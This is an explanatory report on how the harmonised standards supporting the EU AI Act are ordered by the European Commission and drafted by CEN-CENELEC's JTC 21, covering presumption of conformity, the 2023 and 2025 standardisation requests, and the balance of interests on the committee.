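# Who writes the harmonised standards behind the EU AI Act, and how

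## What a harmonised standard is and what it does in EU law

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties for organisations that build or use AI, with heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or identify people by their faces. Many of these duties are short and general. Article 15, for instance, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act gives no figure or test for this. EU lawmakers left that detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that private European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a particular law.

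Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one can gain a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start from the assumption that the company meets the duties the standard covers. A finished standard gives this presumption only once the Commission has cited it, meaning published its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, states the same condition.

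### From the New Approach to the New Legislative Framework

Member states used to have different technical rules for the same goods, which kept products from crossing borders. A Council resolution of 7 May 1985, known as the New Approach, introduced the division of work the EU still uses. EU directives would regulate only the "essential requirements" of general interest. According to the case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, private organisations made up of experts and business representatives would define the technical details.

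In construction, for example, a 1988 directive required that building works not endanger people, domestic animals or property. CEN, one of the private bodies, then wrote standards for individual products, such as crushed rock for foundations. These set out the properties to declare and the tests to run. According to the directive's preamble, the standards "must remain non-mandatory texts". A product that met them could carry the CE marking, the manufacturer's sign of compliance with EU law, and member states could not obstruct its sale.

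In 2008 the EU recast the scheme as the New Legislative Framework, with common rules for assessing products and policing the market. The AI Act follows this model. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the framework as a modular set of routes to proving conformity. These range from "internal control", where the company checks itself, to an outside body examining the company's whole quality system, and the standards have to work for every route.

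The system of harmonised standards is harder to apply to AI than to crushed rock. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and Bisconti and Galisai point out that its obligations describe outcomes and processes rather than designs. It is much harder for a committee to specify how much human oversight is enough than to set a limit for sulphur in gravel.

### Who does what

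The Commission orders harmonised standards, checks the finished texts and decides whether to cite them. It recognises three European standards organisations: CEN for most sectors, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC accepted the AI Act work, and JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, which appoint experts and vote on drafts.

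A notified body is a testing or certification organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that check products already on the market and can order a company to correct or withdraw them.

Regulation 1025/2012 governs relations between the European Commission and the standards organisations. The Commission summarised its main provisions in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Article 10 empowers the Commission to request standards and obliges it to evaluate the results. Articles 4 and 5 cover the transparency of standards and stakeholder participation, and Article 24 requires the organisations to report on both every year. Under Article 11, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard that does not meet the law's requirements,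 even after the standard has been cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content, provided that the drafters have followed the procedure and the text matches the law.

### The duties that standards are meant to spell out

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December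 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, list the technical requirements as Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 adds a duty on the company's own organisation. In plain words:

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify, analyse and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse |
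| 10 | Data | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Keep a file from which authorities and notified bodies can judge compliance |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Give the organisations that use the system enough information to understand its output and use it properly |
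| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it throughout the system's life |
| 17 | Quality management | Run documented procedures across the company, including risk management and monitoring after the system is on the market |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns some of these articles into questions for providers to ask themselves, such as whether the system has human oversight and whether it is accurate and robust. A provider can only answer yes using an agreed measure, which standards are supposed to supply.

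Chapter V of the Act separately covers general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. Their providers have duties whatever the model is used for. If a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model, the tool is a high-risk system and its provider must comply with Articles 9 to 15 and 17, while the model's developer must comply with Chapter V. The standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. General-purpose models have a Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

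### What Article 40 grants

Article 40(1) of the Act attaches the presumption to cited standards, for high-risk systems and, in principle, general-purpose models (full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). A provider may follow all or part of a standard, but the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A provider that follows a cited standard on logging therefore has the presumption for Article 12, but not for the training data requirements in Article 10. According to the European Commission's public answers on AI standards, each cited standard will include an annex showing which of the Act's requirements its clauses cover.

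The wording of Article 40(1) leaves it unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, on quality management. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) refers to the requirements "set out in Section 2" of the Act's third chapter, which contains Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3. Yet the Commission has ordered a quality management standard, and when the European Union amended Article 40(2) in 2026, it referred to a presumption of conformity with requirements in "Sections 2 and 3". Lawmakers evidently expect the presumption to cover Article 17, but they left Article 40(1) unchanged, so a provider relying on a cited quality management standard might one day have to argue that the presumption applies.

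Following a standard remains voluntary. A provider can prove by other means that its system meets the Act, and the Omnibus confirmed one alternative for cybersecurity. A system that satisfies the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Without a standard, though, a provider has to defend its own approach "line by line", as Bisconti and Galisai put it, and each assessor has to judge evidence unlike any other provider's. The extra work will probably be hardest on small firms, and it makes following a standard less optional commercially than it is legally.

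The presumption can also be rebutted. The European Commission says in its public answers on AI standards that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity. A market surveillance authority could do so by showing that the provider did not really follow the standard, or that the system falls short of the Act despite following it, since the provider must still meet the Act's requirements. The Commission therefore overstated the effect when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant".

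### When a standard replaces the outside assessor

For biometric systems there is more at stake than the burden of proof. The rule is in Article 43(1), and the official text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page applies it to point 1 of Annex III: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A provider that has applied harmonised standards to show compliance may choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body, which examines its quality management system and technical documentation. (Common specifications, technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself, open the same choice.)

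A provider must go to a notified body if it has applied no harmonised standard or only part of one, or if no standard exists and no common specifications are available. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to examine only the restricted part. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority does the notified body's job.

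An experiment by Autischer and colleagues illustrates this. They rebuilt the emotion recognition software behind an art installation in which a film's plot changes with the viewer's facial expression, and classed it as high-risk under Annex III. They then put it through a full self-certification against an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. The first version lacked the demographic data needed to judge fairness. The improved version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria on reliability and fairness, the two of its six dimensions that they examined. They still concluded that no such catalogue can replace harmonised standards. If there were no cited standard or common specifications to apply, a company selling such a system would need a notified body under Article 43(1), however good its own test results were.

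The quality of the biometric standards matters because, once they are cited, a provider that applies them in full can put an emotion recognition system on the market without an outside body examining it first. If the standards are lax, the authorities have to catch the problem after the system is on the market.

For other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, providers assess their own systems under Article 43(2) whether or not they follow a standard, although the Commission may later require assessment by notified bodies. For products under Annex I, existing product law sets the procedure. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in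 Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act.

### Private texts as part of EU law

The leading judgment on the legal nature of harmonised standards arose from a dispute over crushed rock. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. The Irish High Court blamed pyrite in the rock. It found that the rock failed, particularly on sulphur content, to meet the Irish version of EN 13242:2002, a CEN standard that the Commission had cited in 2003. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court, among other things, whether the EU court could interpret such a standard.

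In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), case C-613/14, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could interpret a harmonised standard. It ruled that a standard whose reference has been published "forms part of EU law", because its provisions determine whether a product is presumed to comply with the legislation. The judges accepted that a private organisation had written the text. But the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published its reference. The Commission's order required CEN to submit a work programme for approval, report every year and hand over final drafts so that the Commission could confirm that they complied. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but the Court held that this did not change the standard's legal effects.

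Lawyers disagree about how far the finding in *James Elliott* extends. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) confines it to the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. The formal ruling supports that reading, since on this point it settles only jurisdiction. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, sees the case as opening the way for European judges to become more closely involved in technical standardisation. Later developments have favoured this broader view. The Court relied on the same finding in a March 2024 case about public access to standards, and the European Commission now reads *James Elliott* as underlining its own final responsibility for quality control. The finding does not make standards compulsory, but it lets a court rule on the meaning of a clause written in JTC 21.

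The judgment also limited the presumption. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the presumption exists to let products circulate in the EU, so a national judge need not apply it when deciding whether goods were fit for purpose under a sales contract. The test methods in EN 13242 also did not bind the Irish courts when they established what was wrong with the rock. The ruling concerned the construction directive, but by the same reasoning a hospital could probably sue the supplier of a faulty diagnostic system even if the supplier had followed every cited standard.

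## How the Commission orders the standards

The Commission orders harmonised standards through a standardisation request, a decision that lists the standards wanted, sets conditions on their content and gives a delivery date.

The European Commission has issued two such requests for AI. The first, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), is numbered C(2023)3215 and known to standards bodies as M/593. The Commission issued it while the AI Act was still a proposal. The second, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871 or M/613, repealed and replaced the first.

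### From work programme to acceptance

Each year the European Commission publishes a work programme announcing which standards it intends to request, and it then circulates a draft request for comment. The 2022 programme listed AI as an urgent need. The Commission sent out its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) on 5 December 2022 and asked for comments by 3 January, allowing four weeks that included Christmas. For the 2023 request, it consulted the three European standards organisations, the EU-funded stakeholder organisations and member states' experts on information technology standards.

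In 2025 the Commission also consulted the AI Board, where member states' authorities sit. *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a slide deck by André, a Commission official, says the Act obliges the Commission to consult the Advisory Forum too, a body of companies, civil society groups and academics. The Forum did not exist yet, so the Commission issued the second request without its advice. The Forum has since held its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

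After the consultation, member states' representatives vote on the draft in a committee set up under Article 22 of Regulation 1025/2012. The Commission then adopts the decision, and the standards bodies choose whether to accept it. If CEN and CENELEC had refused in 2023, the work would have had no basis. In 2025, the Commission included a clause meant to revive the 2023 request if they refused, but it cited the wrong decision number. The error had no effect because CEN and CENELEC carried on under the new request.

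### Ordering standards for a law still under negotiation

The Commission ordered the standards early so that they would be ready when the Act's duties began. *Standardisation Request AI*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, welcomed the early order. But the Act's wording was not yet final, so in 2023 the Commission asked for "European" standards rather than harmonised ones, and warned that a request for harmonised standards might follow.

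CEN and CENELEC had until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards. They had to submit a work programme within four months and report every six months. In the programme they had to explain how they would give all relevant interests appropriate representation, including small firms, consumer organisations and trade unions, and in the reports they had to describe what they had done to achieve this.

The December 2022 draft had been stricter. It would have made CEN and CENELEC supply evidence that small firms and civil society were involved, and report any "undue interference" that threatened the public interest. The Commission dropped the interference clause and softened the evidence requirement to a duty to "facilitate" participation and explain how. There is no quota and no stated penalty for an unbalanced committee. Article 40(3) of the final Act refers to "balanced" representation, and the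 Commission repeated the word in the preamble to the 2025 request but kept the softer wording in the reporting duty.

The Commission wanted the public interest to have "a prominent role". Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, pointed out that it was unclear how the Commission would check this when some participants' business models might conflict with the public interest. Neither request requires CEN and CENELEC to disclose whom the experts work for. A complaint about this secrecy led to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

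### The ten areas, and what changed in 2025

Both requests cover the same ten areas. The table shows the article named in the 2025 request alongside some of the detail in the annexes to the first request, the European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023).

| Area | Article of the Act | Detail given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | A continuous process over the system's whole life, in a form that market surveillance authorities can use |
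| Data governance and quality | 10 | Procedures for finding and correcting bias, including discrimination through proxy data |
| Logging | 12 | Automatic logs that make the system traceable |
| Transparency | 13 | Instructions suited to professional and other users |
| Human oversight | 14 | Two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | Metrics and levels, specific to certain systems where justified |
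| Robustness | 15(4) | Errors, faults, inconsistencies and interaction with the surroundings |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Defences against, for example, poisoned training data |
| Quality management | 17 | Continuing compliance in the seven areas from data to cybersecurity |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Procedures for self-assessment and outside assessment, and criteria for assessors' competence |

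For every area except accuracy and conformity assessment, the 2025 annex replaces this detail with an instruction to "comprehensively cover all elements" of the relevant article. The new formula, which applies to eight of the ten areas, ties the standards to the final law and makes gaps easier to spot. It also drops some of the earlier detail, including the criteria for assessors' competence. Technical documentation (Article 11) gets no standard of its own, so CEN and CENELEC must cover it in the others, mainly the one on quality management.

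For the first nine areas, the Commission ordered harmonised standards, plus other documents "if necessary". For the tenth, conformity assessment, it will accept either a harmonised standard or another document, so the result may carry no presumption of conformity. The request's preamble also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, without Article 17, so the request doesn't settle whether the presumption extends to quality management.

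In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission wrongly described the 2025 request as covering "Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43". The request also covers Article 9, on risk management, which appears in the preamble and the annex and is the first item on the list. The reply gives the reporting interval as six months, which was the rule in 2023, but the interval has been three months since June 2025.

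The Commission first planned to amend the old request, but the changes grew until it decided that a replacement would be clearer. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) still describes the new request, M/613, as an amendment. André's slides from early 2024 gave mid-2024 as the date for the new request. It came about a year later, so for most of the first year after the Act entered into force, the drafters were still working from the old request, which was based on the proposed Act.

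The new deadline for every standard, 31 August 2025, is odd because the plan for writing them was due at about the same time. The Commission signed the decision on 23 June, and CEN and CENELEC had two months from notification to update their work programme. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), circulated in January, already contained the August date, and apparently nobody changed it when adoption took another five months. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that by April the standards bodies already expected to finish in 2026.

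JTC 21's secretariat instead put the new deadline at August 2026 in its slides for member states, which are included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). That would have been more realistic, but the 2025 date appears twice in the decision, so a typing error there is unlikely. The request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk duties now apply. Any standard unfinished by then would presumably need an extension or a third request.

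The Commission never made some of the requests announced in André's slides. According to the slides, the Act also required it to ask for documents on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems use, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. The Commission kept the original ten areas, which include neither topic, nor anything else on general-purpose models.

### One set of rules for every sector

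The Act imposes the same requirements on a recruitment tool as on a diagnostic system, so the Commission ordered "horizontal" standards, which apply to all high-risk systems. It also allowed "vertical specifications" for particular uses or sectors. A single set of standards is quicker to write than one for each industry, and a company that sells to both hospitals and schools has to learn only one set.

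The drawback of a general standard is that it can rarely set a limit. Shrishak gives the example of cancer diagnosis, where a system can score well on accuracy and still miss many people who have the disease. In recruitment, the worst error would be different. The 2023 request therefore asked for accuracy metrics and oversight measures specific to certain systems "where justified". In other cases, the standards had to give manufacturers at least a range of technical options to choose from. This is workable, but it leaves much of the difficult judgement to the manufacturer.

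The Commission seems to have dropped half of this arrangement from the 2025 request by accident. The general part still refers to Section 2.5 for specific requirements on human oversight, but that section now contains only the instruction to cover Article 14. The Commission did add express permission to write for biometric systems, where following a standard can spare the provider an outside assessment. These systems probably need specific rules the most.

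### International texts or European ones

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, also write AI standards. CEN can adopt an ISO text under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC has a similar arrangement with IEC. Adoption saves drafting time and lets a company use one document in many markets. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission still prefers international standards, unless they do not fit the Act.

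An international standard may define risk differently from the Act or serve another purpose. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm includes harm to people's fundamental rights. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, unsuitable for Article 17 partly because of such differences. If the Commission cited such a standard anyway, a company could gain a presumption of conformity by doing something the law does not ask for.

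The Commission tightened its wording on international standards between 2022 and 2025. The December 2022 draft let CEN and CENELEC adopt international standards if they adapted them to EU law. The 2023 request allowed adoption and cooperation, provided the results fully matched European values and "specificities", a vague term that gives drafters little guidance. By 2025 the Commission's position was that harmonised standards "should not be based on" ISO or IEC texts unless they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

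That sentence is in the preamble, but the annex backs it with binding rules. A standard may not contradict the Act's definitions. Any difference must appear in the foreword and in Annex Z, the table that links clauses to legal requirements. A clause that merely refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the law, so a European standard cannot be little more than a reference to an ISO document. The stricter policy is right for texts with this legal effect, but it takes more time, and the drafters received it two years into the work.

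### Fundamental-rights expertise

European product standards had mostly dealt with safety. The European Commission (2025) accepted, in reply to questions from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, that fundamental rights might look like "a new challenge" for these standards. It pointed to the "strong references" in its standardisation request to inclusivity and the need for expertise.

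In its 2022 draft, the Commission wanted rights expertise "guaranteed" and experts' involvement planned in the work programme. The wording in both adopted requests is weaker. CEN and CENELEC must "gather relevant expertise" and explain how they ensured that the standards conform with EU law on fundamental rights and data protection. They could meet the expertise requirement by giving experts a seat on every drafting group or by holding a single workshop. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ho-Dac (2023) had already criticised the draft for linking standards to fundamental rights without any guidance on how the two relate.

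There is a case for leaving this loose, since national standards bodies appoint the experts and the Commission cannot. The Commission could still have asked a rights body for a written opinion on each draft, giving its own reviewers something to check without affecting the appointments.

### Why ETSI was not asked

The Commission addressed its 2023 request only to CEN and CENELEC, noting that the two had declared the work within their competence. It gave no other reason for leaving out ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, though it acknowledged in the request that ETSI had relevant expertise, especially in security.

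The Commission probably left ETSI out because of how it is governed. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that an earlier version of the request had included all three bodies, and that the Commission had criticised ETSI for letting non-European players influence it and for being slow to reform. Companies take part in ETSI directly rather than through national delegations, and ETSI presents this "direct-representation" model and its industry-led process as strengths. In February 2022 the Commission proposed that only national delegates from the EU and the European Economic Area handle its requests, to limit outside influence.

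Bitkom objected that the exclusion would badly hurt a large part of European industry. As a compromise, the Commission required CEN and CENELEC to take account of ETSI's work, but it later weakened this requirement. The 2022 draft required them to consult ETSI and explain any failure to agree on its contribution. By 2025, they only had to "endeavour" to find suitable ways to cooperate.

The European Commission has not excluded ETSI from all its requests. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), for the Cyber Resilience Act, went to all three bodies. Preiss and Newman (2026), in *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap*, report that ETSI's head wants it to have a larger role in AI. In October 2026 the Commission proposed letting other standards developers contribute and setting clearer deadlines in its requests, according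 to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

### How much detail to prescribe

The Commission's requests mostly said what the standards must achieve, not how. The standards had to contain technical specifications, test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "to the necessary extent" in the 2023 request and "where applicable" in the 2025 one. They also had to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defined as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This approach leaves the technical details to engineers, and a test written into a Commission decision would be slow to update.

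When the request is vague, the drafters have to guess how much is enough. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. According to the European Commission, the main problems were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The 2023 request had been vague on the first two. It asked for detail only as far as necessary and for links between the areas to be explicit only "as far as possible". The vagueness was probably not the only cause, since the subject is new and many of the experts had never written a standard. Still, the drafters had worked for well over a year before they learned from this full review what the Commission expected.

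The 2025 request is firmer than the earlier one about how the standards fit together. The ten areas must form "one system", and each standard must state which legal requirements it does not cover. The request is hardly clearer about the level of detail. For accuracy, the Commission repeated the Act's word "appropriate" and asked for specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy", so the people on the committee decide what that level is.

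## Who sits on the committee and whose interests shape the text

People join JTC 21 through a national standards body or an organisation that the committee has admitted as an observer, never as private individuals. An observer's expert can argue over a draft as much as anyone else, but only the national bodies vote.

### Routes to a seat

An expert, or more often the expert's employer, usually starts by joining the standards body in the expert's own country and asking for a place on its mirror committee for AI, which decides the country's position on each draft. The national body then appoints experts to JTC 21's working groups, which write the text, and sends delegates to its plenary meetings, which make strategic decisions. Under CENELEC's rules for joint committees, each country has one common delegation. When choosing people, national members should see that "all interests affected by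 the work are properly taken into account".

This route is easier for some than for others. In a survey annexed to the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review* (2024), 8 of 14 member states said they had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standards work. ANEC, the EU-funded consumer organisation, says many national committees still have limited consumer and public-interest representation.

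The four EU-funded stakeholder organisations can take part without going through the national bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a slide deck for committee officers, lists their rights. (The title refers to an annex of Regulation 1025/2012, not to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.) The organisations may join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, with the same drafting rights as the other experts. They may also file a favourable or unfavourable "opinion" on a draft, which the national bodies see while they are voting but which does not count towards the result. ETUC, the trade union confederation, which presented part of the deck, seldom files such opinions and considers that this right has "limited teeth".

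These organisations can affect the vote itself only by persuading the national committees one by one. ETUC would need an expert in each of the 34 CEN and CENELEC member countries, and it does not have them.

Other European organisations can ask to join or to set up a formal liaison. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records who came to the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen. ANEC, ETUC and the small-business organisation SBS attended, as did non-profits such as Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, sent people as part of national delegations. Unlike ANEC and ETUC, it therefore had a voice inside a delegation that votes.

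Seven Commission officials are also registered as non-voting observers, and five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act.

### What a seat costs

A company has to pay its national body a membership fee before it can ask to join the delegation. The fee is no real barrier for a multinational, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation based on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in AI standards work. Experts usually also pay for their own travel and hotels. Plenaries have taken place in Dublin, Bath, Turin and Copenhagen, and the Copenhagen one lasted four days.

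Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting her organisation's comments while attending meetings was a full-time job. An expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents, and then sat beside people with twenty years of experience who knew the rules by heart.

A company can treat the cost of taking part as an investment, since it will have to comply with the standards to sell its products, but a trade union gets no such return. Before joining any committee, ETUC asks whether the project directly affects workers, whether it has someone with the expertise and whether it can afford to stay for several years. The Commission covers some of these costs through StandICT.eu, which funds experts who need financial support, and through grants for recruiting experts from societal organisations, universities and small firms.

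Small AI companies also take little part in standards work. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, ranging from 5 to 4,000 employees and including Mistral and Helsing. Only a small fraction took an active part in standards work or formal consultations. Most of the small and medium-sized ones took part rarely or irregularly, mainly because they lacked the resources or the knowledge. Kilian has a stake in the subject as a board member of the German AI Association and head of an AI testing firm, but the finding is consistent with what civil society groups report.

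### Working groups, leaders and size

JTC 21 has five working groups, and each has its own share of the Commission's order.

| Working group | Main work |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic Advisory Group | An overview of how the standards fit together; a forum on technical overlaps; a task group on inclusiveness |
| 2. Operational aspects | Risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| 3. Engineering aspects | Datasets, bias, computer vision and language processing; logging and the robustness of neural networks, both led by ISO and IEC |
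| 4. Foundational and societal aspects | The "trustworthiness framework", on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness |
| 5. Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems |

Under CEN's rules, the secretariat nominates the committee's chair, and the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC appoint them. JTC 21 appoints the convenors, who lead the working groups. Sebastian Hallensleben was the chair and Patrick Bezombes the vice-chair when Corporate Europe Observatory published its report.

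Published figures for the size of the committee range from 200 to 1,000 because they count different people. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists over 300 people from more than 20 countries. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts over 1,000, including people in the national bodies. Kilian and colleagues attribute a similar number to the mirror committees.

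Far fewer people write the standards than follow the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. The Copenhagen plenary drew about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. Five writers per country would make 110, which is probably too high because small countries can spare fewer people. Luxembourg's whole national committee has 28 delegates, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and it also follows the AI work of ISO and IEC. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that in July 2024 JTC 21's chair and convenors called new experts "essential".

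### Two counts with opposite results

CEN and CENELEC do not publish who the experts work for, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own list. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people identified as participants in other members' posts or conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 78 (55 per cent) represented corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 (16 per cent) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. The remaining 29 (20 per cent) were in none of these groups.

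More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for US corporations, including four current employees each of Microsoft and IBM and two of Amazon. All four representatives of Chinese companies came from Huawei.

Even if all 24 consultants on the list worked for US firms, they and the US corporate staff would make up only about 26 per cent of it. This does not support the claim by Kilian and colleagues that major US technology and consulting companies are often the majority of participants. The claim might still be true of particular meetings, as one JTC 21 expert recalled being the only European in the room.

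The 55 per cent figure depends on what people say about themselves online. This biases it towards consultants, who can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while ministry officials gain little from mentioning theirs. Corporate Europe Observatory's list also covers less than three-quarters of the experts registered at the time. The organisation acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every name, but it saw no reason to expect a bias.

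Membership lists from three national AI committees avoid the LinkedIn problem and also show an industry majority. Industry made up more than half of the French committee, and civil society 4 per cent. Over half of the British committee's 89 members came from industry, and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 on the list came from industry, and the Philips group had more branches on it than there were civil society organisations.

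The other count comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent to the committee's experts on 14 March 2025. It also covered nationality, gender, time commitments and familiarity with the Act. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission did not say how many people had replied, and only participants can access the results.

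Two months before the questionnaire went out, the Commission accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The membership is unlikely to have changed that much by the spring. More likely, some groups answered more readily than others, or the questionnaire categorised people differently.

### How the same committee can give both results

In a hypothetical committee of 300 experts, companies and consultancies employ 165, or 55 per cent. If 40 per cent of those 165 answer a questionnaire, and 60 per cent of the other 135 do, the survey gets 66 replies from business and 81 from everyone else. Business then accounts for about 45 per cent of the replies, although it holds 55 per cent of the seats.

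A gap in response rates of that size is quite plausible. The survey was about inclusiveness, and a trade union representative chairs the group that ran it, so people who worry about the balance of interests had more reason to reply.

How people are labelled can change the result even if everybody answers. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as business because companies pay them, but a consultant who works alone may well tick "independent". The table applies this to the 143 names, assuming for now that the 29 unsorted people have no ties to business.

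| Treatment of the 24 consultants | Business | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All counted as business | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| 7 counted as independent | 71 (49.7%) | 72 (50.3%) |
| All counted as independent | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

Seven consultants are enough to reverse the majority, and the assumption about the 29 matters even more. If all 29 worked for trade associations or commercial testing firms, for example, the business share could be as high as 75 per cent. SBS is also hard to classify because it is one of the EU-funded stakeholder organisations but represents companies.

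Corporate Europe Observatory's figure is the more useful of the two for now, because readers can see how it was derived and dispute the categories. The questionnaire may have reached more of the right people, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how many replied and how "independent" was defined.

CEN and CENELEC should be able to produce a better count without another survey. Under CEN's rules, working group experts confirm their employer when they sign the list of participants, and their sponsor if someone else is paying. CEN and CENELEC could add up these entries by type of employer and publish the totals without naming anyone. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission for such a breakdown in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied that it held no official statistics,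 and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

### Money and posts for the stakeholder organisations

The EU pays the four stakeholder organisations to take part in standards work. The amounts below are yearly averages that the Commission reported to the Ombudsman. They cover all standards work, from machinery to protective gloves, and AI is only part of it.

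| Organisation | Speaks for | EU funding a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group; set up a task force on AI and consumers |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions |
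| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

This comes to about €4.2 million a year. The Commission says EU funding covers most of the organisations' costs and that the total grew between 2015 and 2023. It also concedes that long projects and the cost of taking part still cause them difficulty.

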